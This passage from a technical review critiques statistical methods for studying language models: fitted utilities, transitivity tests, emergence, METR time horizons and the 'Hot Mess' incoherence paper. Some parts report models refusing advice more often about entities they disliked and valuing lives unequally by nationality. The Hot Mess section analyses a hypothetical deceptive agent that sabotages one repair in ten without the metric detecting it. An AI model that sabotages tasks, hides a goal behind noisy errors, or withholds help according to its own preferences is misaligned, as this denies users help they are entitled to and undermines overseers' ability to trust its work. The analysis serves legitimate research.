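But the researchers fitted and scored the potential on the same steps. The data include at most 1,381 pairs of formulas with steps in both directions, and the potential has a separate adjustable number for each formula, so even random log-ratios would produce a sizeable correlation. If 1,381 pairs connected 700 formulas into one network, a least-squares fit to random numbers would give a correlation of about 0.71. With 1,170 formulas, it would give 0.92. These figures are only a guide, because the action isn't a least-squares criterion and the one-way steps also affect the fit.

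A potential with one number per formula can't predict anything about a formula the agent has never visited. Song and colleagues therefore used language models to search for a function that calculates the potential from the formula itself. The best one after 4,000 rounds has 49 parameters, including penalties for long formulas and for absolute values. Describing thousands of formulas with 49 numbers is a simplification, and the function also makes predictions about new formulas that could be wrong.

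The researchers looked at the 9,769 moves with an estimated probability above 5%. On the 49-parameter function, 69.56% of them went downhill, 25.83% went uphill and the rest stayed level. But a model whose output didn't depend on its prompt would still mostly move from less popular formulas to more popular ones, so most of its moves would go downhill on any potential that tracks popularity. The function was also tuned on the same database, which gave it an advantage. Since the data come from ten runs, the researchers could tune it on nine and count the downhill moves in the tenth. They could then compare that count with the count for a simple rule, such as giving shorter formulas a lower potential.

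The agent tends to move to formulas with a low potential even when they don't fit the measurements better. If the function did well on the tenth run, it could help users spot these moves.

Another of the paper's predictions can't test detailed balance. If the agent draws several candidates and accepts one only when at least $n$ of them agree, the potential should be multiplied by about $n$. But when a move is rare, the chance of drawing it $n$ times is roughly proportional to its probability raised to the power $n$, so every log-ratio grows by a factor of about $n$ whether or not the model has a potential.

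### Baselines for repeated runs

Kaplanski ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in pairs of undisturbed 30-step runs, and the two runs in a pair ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Kaplanski also ran the model with passages inserted into its text and compared each of these runs with an undisturbed one. The share ending in different clusters was highest for insertions of 400 tokens, at 67%, about 32 percentage points above the rate for undisturbed pairs.

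Whether a change lasts depends partly on how much of the earlier text remains in the model's input. In the main set-up, the input included only the latest 12,000 characters, and about 36% of runs with 400-token insertions ended outside their original cluster. When the input included the whole text, the figure was about 50%, and it reached 75–80% with 1,500-token insertions. A conversation can therefore return to its usual state because the disturbance has dropped out of the model's input. An observer who didn't know about the limit could mistake this for the pull of an attractor.

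The choice of state can also determine the result in advance. In another version of the experiment, each output replaced all the earlier text, and the inserted passage became the next state. Nearly every run then switched clusters, because the experimenter had put the run in a new cluster by inserting the passage. When the passage was in the model's input but didn't become the state, only 12–32% of runs switched.

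With the whole text available, Kaplanski found what looked like a structural asymmetry between attractors. After insertions of 1,500 tokens, 51% of runs moved to a new cluster and were there again at the end, compared with only 32% after 2,000 tokens and 41% after 3,000. The longer insertions combined different passages, which could have explained the dip, but repeating a single passage produced almost the same result. About half of the dip came from timing, because the cluster recorded at the moment of insertion mostly reflected the inserted text rather than the model's response.

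Kaplanski then let the runs continue for another 50 steps and sorted them into the same clusters as before. The dip shrank from 14.3 percentage points to 3.9, and its margin of error now included zero. The runs had still been changing at 30 steps. Anthropic's conversations also stopped after 30 turns, and Ko and Geiping's debates stopped after 20.

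## Utility functions fitted to forced choices

Researchers have tested utility functions harder than attractors and potentials. Utility functions are used to claim that a language model's choices between outcomes reflect a single set of values that assigns a number to each outcome. In February 2025 researchers fitted such numbers to the choices of 23 models and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. In 2026 one group tested whether models' choices have the structure that a single set of values would produce, and another tested whether the fitted values affect how well a model works.

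### Fitting values to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also presented the options in both orders, because models without a clear preference often pick the same letter every time.

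They then fitted a version of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. In this version, the value of outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with its own mean $m_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(z)$, with

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and each option's mean serves as its utility. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and $x$ is chosen 84% of the time.

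A model that gives each of 500 outcomes a mean and a standard deviation has 1,000 parameters, of which only 998 are free because the zero point and the scale are arbitrary. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about only some of these pairs, but the fit could still have failed in many ways.

For larger models, the fitted means more often predicted which option the model would choose more often in test comparisons. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices less often formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. A model that chose by flipping coins would produce one 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results for three choices are cycles. Coherence arguments assume that advanced systems will have preferences of this kind, and researchers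 had now measured some.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In two OpenAI models, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers posed the forced choices in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions in the middle of long software logs. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

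Some of these values were disturbing. The researchers reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such exchange rates, they fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

which can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose a model is so insensitive to numbers that it chooses saving ten people over saving one only 59% of the time. If it also chooses one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time, with the same amount of noise, its exchange rate is ten to one. The ratio therefore depends as much on how the model responds to numbers as on how it responds to countries.

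Coherence alone doesn't show that the fitted numbers are values. A model that knows the populations of American cities will answer "which is larger?" consistently, and a utility function will fit those answers very well without showing that the model values New York above Denver. Larger models also know more about which outcomes people consider better, so their answers would become more consistent even if they were only reporting common opinion. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more closely, and suspect overlapping training data is the reason. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) raises a similar problem for measurements inside networks. A pattern that predicts a preference for maths problems may encode only that a problem is about maths.

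### The transitivity test

A low rate of circles is a fairly weak requirement. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The ranking A, B, C gets all three directions right, so it would score perfectly in a test of accuracy. But if every option's value is equally noisy, these percentages are impossible. A's lead over C includes its lead over B, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time. In general,

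$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}) \qquad \text{whenever } p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12$$

Decision theorists call this rule strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model makes a more exact prediction, 84% in this example, but the rule holds for any equal-noise model, whatever the shape of the noise. Choices that break the rule therefore count against all equal-noise models.

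Chawla, Thompson and Young published the test in September 2026 in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the pedestrian that a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They tested each model on all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

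The researchers ranked the items by average win rate and examined every triplet. In the example above, A's 55% falls 15 percentage points short of the required 70%. They averaged these shortfalls over all 19,600 triplets in a task. Some shortfall is inevitable, because a true rate of 70% may come out as 65% in a sample. To estimate how much to expect from sampling alone, they used a null model with a single ordering, in which an item's chance of winning depended only on how far its average win rate exceeded its opponent's. They fitted a rising curve to this relationship and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

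The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task, and remained so when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. The size of the excess varied widely. It was typically a negligible 0.02 percentage points per triplet for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, but about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians.

The control for labels was weaker than the others. The published algorithm assigns each pair of items two random letters and keeps them for every repeat. If a model tends to pick Q over J, the item labelled Q has an advantage that more repeats won't remove. The advantage would differ from pair to pair, so it could create shortfalls even in a model with a single ordering. Drawing new letters for every question would rule out this explanation.

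### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues proposed that a language model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent. Suppose a model ranks drinks in one of three ways, each a third of the time:

- tea, coffee, water
- coffee, water, tea
- water, tea, coffee

Tea beats coffee in two of the three rankings, coffee beats water in two, and water beats tea in two. The combined choices form a cycle, although no single ranking does. Ramon Llull described this problem in thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

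The researchers' mixture model allows up to five orderings:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ordering $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the probability that it chooses at random instead, and $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in that ordering. With 50 items, the formula has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for a Bradley-Terry model, so a better fit would be weak evidence for the formula.

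The researchers therefore compared how well the models predicted held-out choices. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from a fit to the other four. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases. It improved predictions most for pedestrians and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and cities. A preference for certain letters couldn't have produced these gains, because the letters for each held-out pair were drawn at random.

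In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ordering. These were Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes, Gemma 3 12B on every task except pedestrians, OLMo on half-lives, and Qwen 3.6 on jokes. But the transitivity test had shown violations in these cases too. For Gemma 3 on half-lives, the excess shortfall was about 4 percentage points. If there was only one ordering there, something other than switching between orderings caused the violations.

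The orderings are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ordering ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, which together account for 41% of its choices, rank it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call such cases structured confusion, and reserve "value pluralism" for moral and aesthetic judgements. The same formula fits both, so the distinction comes from the subject of the question.

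In simulations, the researchers recovered up to four orderings well but had more trouble with five. The effective number of orderings was about 4.9 for DeepSeek on pedestrians and for OLMo on cities, close to the researchers' limit of five. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings. Better prediction therefore supports some structure beyond a single equal-noise ranking, but it doesn't establish how many orderings a model has.

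### Unequal noise and true cycles

Chawla and colleagues present their result as evidence against the kind of model used in 2025. They write that every random utility model, including Thurstone's, obeys strong stochastic transitivity. This is true when all items are equally noisy, but the 2025 model gives each outcome its own standard deviation, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

Let A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula gives

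$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) \approx 0.63$$

$$P(B \succ C) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1.00$$

$$P(A \succ C) = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) \approx 0.75$$

Under the rule, A should beat C almost every time, but it does so only 75% of the time. B is always slightly better than C, while A's value varies so much that it often falls below both. Assigning each outcome a single mean still ranks all three correctly.

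Rejecting the null model therefore doesn't refute the 2025 fits. The held-out comparison doesn't either, because it included only Bradley-Terry models and the mixture. A model with unequal noise would need 98 free parameters for 50 items, far fewer than the mixture's 254. If it predicted held-out choices as well as the mixture did, there would be less reason to think that a model switches between orderings.

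True cycles would still count against the 2025 model, which can't produce them however unequal the noise is. GPT-OSS 20B's answers about pedestrians include an apparent cycle. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. One cycle among 19,600 triplets could be due to chance in sampling. The average shortfall can't show how common such cycles are, because it combines them with milder violations that unequal noise could explain. The researchers would need to count the cycles and compare that number with the number a fitted unequal-noise model produces.

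The low rate of preference cycles in 2025 was also easier to achieve than it may seem. Almost any theory predicts that a model will consistently prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. Choosing among fifty pedestrians who differ mainly in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally involves many more comparisons between nearly equal options.

### The transfer test

A utility function could accurately describe a model's choices without influencing anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in June with seven models and four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations of Chinese passages into English.

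The researchers first asked each model to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. They fitted utilities using the 2025 method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

The next experiment used the outcomes as rewards. In one prompt, a model had to write a competition essay about replacing street parking with bike lanes. If its essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas, an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking. A matching prompt offered an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two essays without knowing about the rewards. If the fitted utilities acted as incentives, the essays written for preferred rewards should have won more often.

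| Comparison | Win rate of the first side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward against less preferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first row covers 8,400 pairs of texts, enough to detect a modest average effect. The preferred reward showed no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but telling a model to try harder clearly helped in 25 of them. Models told to try harder also generally wrote longer texts with rarer words, while preferred rewards made no reliable difference to either.

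The effort result shows that the judges could recognise better work, but it doesn't estimate how much such instructions help in general. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), a post about the experiment, reports that a similar instruction hadn't improved scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers looked for writing tasks where it did help.

The utility theory would predict 50% if both rewards are good and effort has no downside, because an agent that maximises expected utility should then do its best for either one. However, the models weren't doing their best, since they wrote better when told to. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with no stated reward. This counts against the idea that the models were maximising the fitted utilities as they wrote.

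Some readers of the post suspected that the models had recognised the competition as fake. The reply was that the models did worse work when the same kind of prompt involved harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons research. Suspicion also rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same situation, but nobody had collected that data. A professional translator who prefers pandas to cockroaches might translate just as carefully for a cockroach charity as for a panda charity.

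The effect of harmful outcomes gives the theory some support, because it shows that a stated consequence can affect a model's work. A similar effect appeared at the largest differences in utility, where the preferred side won significantly more often. This second effect came entirely from political policies and seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for favoured ones. Models may have learned to resist outcomes they would refuse to assist, which wouldn't require a utility that ranks one good cause above another.

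### Cases where preferences predicted behaviour

The best defense of fitted utilities is that they describe how a model chooses, while its effort may depend on other things. Developers train models to do good work on any acceptable request. That training could keep a preference from showing in the quality of an essay, even if it still shows when the model has to pick between options.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five models from two companies compare 72 entities to which a user might donate. They ranked the entities using the rating system used for chess players, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two entities a user should give money to. The rankings from the comparisons and from the donation advice had correlations of between 0.94 and 0.98.

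This is a fairly easy test because the questions are so similar. A model that ranks charities by how much good they do would answer both the same way, even if the ranking were only a judgement about charities and not a motive of its own. Refusals are more informative. All five models refused to give advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user who asked about such an entity could get less help without knowing why.

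The link was much weaker when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a named entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the models that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches or computer security, though they had too few runs to rule out a small one. They suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect, or that the preferences may be learned associations with little influence on behaviour.

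In *Value Leakage* (July 2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues reported that models' preferences affected choices that should have been random. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and later to pick randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could read a clock to help randomize, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often read the time before deciding how the time would determine its pick. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. The ratings may partly reflect what a model considers good for the user, but they usually predicted its picks better than separate ratings of the user's welfare did.

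Betley and colleagues also ran an experiment on persistence, which is closer to effort. They told models to send money to various recipients through a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the most direct evidence against a general gap between preferences and effort, but it comes from at most 17 recipients. With 17 recipients, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.75. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and they used ratings instead of utilities fitted to forced choices.

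Other results are mixed too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that language models have strong, consistent and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that many don't seem to serve their developers' commercial interests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to questionnaire answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would secure for itself. The mismatch for the partner's payoff and for environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

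An experimenter could separate choice from effort by giving a model two writing tasks, each with its own reward, and a fixed number of words to divide between them. Fitted utilities should then predict which task gets more words. If they did, but the quality of each text depended only on its length, the utilities would predict how the model divides its words without affecting how well it writes.

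## Phase transitions and half-lives inferred from test scores

Many theories of how AI models work start from test scores instead of preferences. Researchers plot the scores against model size or task length, fit a formula, and treat the shape of the curve as evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. On a typical graph, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones score far better. Some researchers read these jumps as phase transitions, like the freezing of water.

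In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
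|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily from one model to the next while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

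Any pass mark can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score that grows with the logarithm of a model's size, on a benchmark that records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 while the score itself rises smoothly, much as a simple threshold could have made Zeeman's dog attack. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement. They accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

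In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models saved at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. They plotted the results against training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Accuracy, the probability assigned to the right answer, and a squared-error score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain threshold, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the pattern. But a curve that is flat and then starts to climb is weaker evidence for a phase transition than several quantities that change abruptly together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports such changes in continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It studied only small models, so it doesn't show what caused the jumps in large models' test scores.

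Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points to add numbers. The models' scores fell into two clusters even on a continuous metric. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A researcher with one run of each size then has a 48% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like a sudden new ability. With many runs of each size, the researcher would instead see the success rate triple.

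The best defence of the original claim is that the strict score is sometimes the one that matters. A ten-digit sum with nine correct digits is still wrong, so someone relying on the model would notice a sudden change even if its cause was gradual. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. It also quotes a study by Lu and colleagues attributing the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. The question remains open. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses abrupt and unpredictable improvements, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

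### A half-life for AI agents

The multiplication in the ten-token example also applies to long tasks if one failed step ruins the whole task. The research organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. For each agent, it fits a curve to success rates against the time a person would need, and reports the "50% time horizon", the time at which the curve passes 50%. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own.

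Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If a task takes a person $t$ minutes and the agent's 50% horizon is $h$, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

which is also the formula for radioactive decay, with $h$ as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% only on tasks of under a minute. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

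The first evidence for the formula was encouraging but limited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the margin of error. Ord judged that the formula fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's curve, using one free parameter per agent instead of two, but he did not test this formally.

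In January 2026 the blogger Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa = 1$ this is Ord's formula, and when $\kappa$ is below 1 the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Twelve days later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. He noted that an extra parameter always improves the fit, but found it convincing that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model.

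METR's own curve is $1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The three formulas can agree on a horizon of 60 minutes and disagree about nearly everything else:

| Curve | 80% success at | 99% success at | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
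| METR's curve, $\beta = 1$ | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

The data don't clearly favour either of the two-parameter curves. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. Telling them apart on very easy tasks, where failures are rare, would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR has about 230, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading agents in 2025.

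METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the curves by holding out whole families of tasks at a time, because similar tasks could give the answer away. A version of METR's curve in which all agents share one slope predicted best, with the Weibull and several others close behind. Unfortunately, the comparison didn't include Ord's formula, which has one free parameter for each agent. The best-performing curve has the same number, plus the shared slope.

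The same analysis shows how much a formula can distort a headline figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

### Whether agents become more reliable as they go

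A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. An agent then succeeds at 45% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 45% at one hour would imply 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The overall failure rate seems to fall because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

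Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less, or any METR curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. We therefore can't identify from these curves how the failure rate changes within a task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failure rates change during a task. In the example, an agent succeeds twice in a row on 36% of one-hour tasks, which equals its success rate in a single run of a two-hour task. The two rates always match if failure rates are constant during a task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The two-run rate would instead match a single run of a task more than twice as long if failure rates fell during a task, or less than twice as long if they rose.

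When Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data, no model showed clear signs of a falling failure rate. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for the five most capable models. In the newer release, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but none showed this when Zhao included only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

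These results depend on repeated runs being independent, which the data can't confirm. They also depend on a two-hour task being like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture, the failure rate could seem to rise even if it stays constant during each task. An experimenter could check this by cutting a long task off at several points and running each version many times.

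### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure this. They reasoned that a model pursuing a wrong goal should make consistent errors, while a "hot mess" should fail differently from one attempt to the next. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

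$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average.

One of their tests, SWE-Bench, asks agents to repair software and checks the result with small automatic tests. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose an agent passes a given test with probability $p$. Its average squared error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is

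$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

which is just the pass rate. Over many tests that count equally, error-incoherence is the probability that a fresh attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed. That is useful to know, but it is a long way from the everyday meaning of "incoherent".

The researchers also used science and general-knowledge exams, questions about AI safety, and an artificial task in which small models imitated an optimisation procedure. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question that had similar accuracy.

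The effect of model size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. On the artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably look more like an industrial accident than like the pursuit of a stable goal. They therefore gave more weight to research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward.

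The definition allows for the mixed results on model size. Suppose a small model passes each of ten tests half the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 50%. Two larger models each have an overall pass rate of 90%. One passes each test 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 90%. The other always passes nine of the tests and always fails the tenth, so its error-incoherence is zero.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a model that makes almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that most of the results on model size showed incoherence staying the same or falling, and that none of them supported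 conclusions about superintelligent systems.

In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Another researcher apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, noting that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of its three kinds of evidence. One of the two was a survey of people's opinions about animals, organisations and AI models, which is weak evidence about how models fail. The second researcher also argued that trends measured in small systems often extend to large ones and predict better than thought experiments.

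The two sides also disagreed about scheming. The researcher replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its errors would appear as bias. That holds if the model acts on its goal every time. But an otherwise perfect agent that sabotaged one repair in ten, chosen at random, would pass each test 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence would be 90%, even though every failure served the same goal. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, which is more sympathetic, also argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

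The link between incoherence and longer reasoning is the strongest finding, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. In an experiment in the original paper, errors became slightly less incoherent with a larger reasoning budget for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is unsure rather than the cause of its scattered errors.

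### Forecasts made before the data

The 2022 account of emergence couldn't forecast when an ability would appear, because it defined emergent abilities as ones that nobody could extrapolate. The formula $p^{10}$ predicts that jumps will shrink under a continuous score, and they mostly did when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing results. It could also be used to forecast the scores of future models. If accuracy per token has gone from 0.7 to 0.8 and someone expects 0.9 next, the share of entirely correct answers should rise from 11% to 35%. Du and colleagues' account implies that two models of different sizes will have the same abilities if their training loss is the same.

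The bias-variance formula doesn't predict anything by itself, because it holds for any set of answers. The prediction came from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who suggested in words, before working on the paper, that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. When the team measured this in language models, they found what their revised blog post calls an inconsistent relationship between intelligence and coherence.

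Ord's formula produced the most specific forecast. Using METR's estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes in early 2025. By March 2026 Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the forecast looks right.

The forecast looks right because two errors cancelled out. METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by 2.4. But the 80% horizon was shorter, relative to the 50% horizon, than a constant failure rate implies. At a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 12 hours should come with an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. The choice of curve could explain part of this gap, since METR found that reasonable alternatives lower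 recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Forecasts of future horizons also depend on which trend is fitted to the data. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four trends that matched the newer METR data equally well but gave very different forecasts. A commenter on Moss's post replied that some of these trends would fit badly if Moss included the data going back to 2019.

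One informal forecast based on the Weibull curve was wrong. Before Hamilton added Claude Opus 4.5 to the analysis, Ord was quite sure that its $\kappa$ would be closer to the human value, because the model had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. The estimate came out close to those of other AI models, which puzzled Ord, though he thought noise in the data might explain it.

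## Information and geometry inside networks

Curves fitted to test scores can't show how a model reaches its answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can record the activity of every unit on any input, then alter that activity and see how the output changes. These measurements can distinguish between theories that fit the outputs equally well. But researchers need null models here too, because a large network produces so many numbers that it is easy to find patterns that mean little.

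### The information bottleneck

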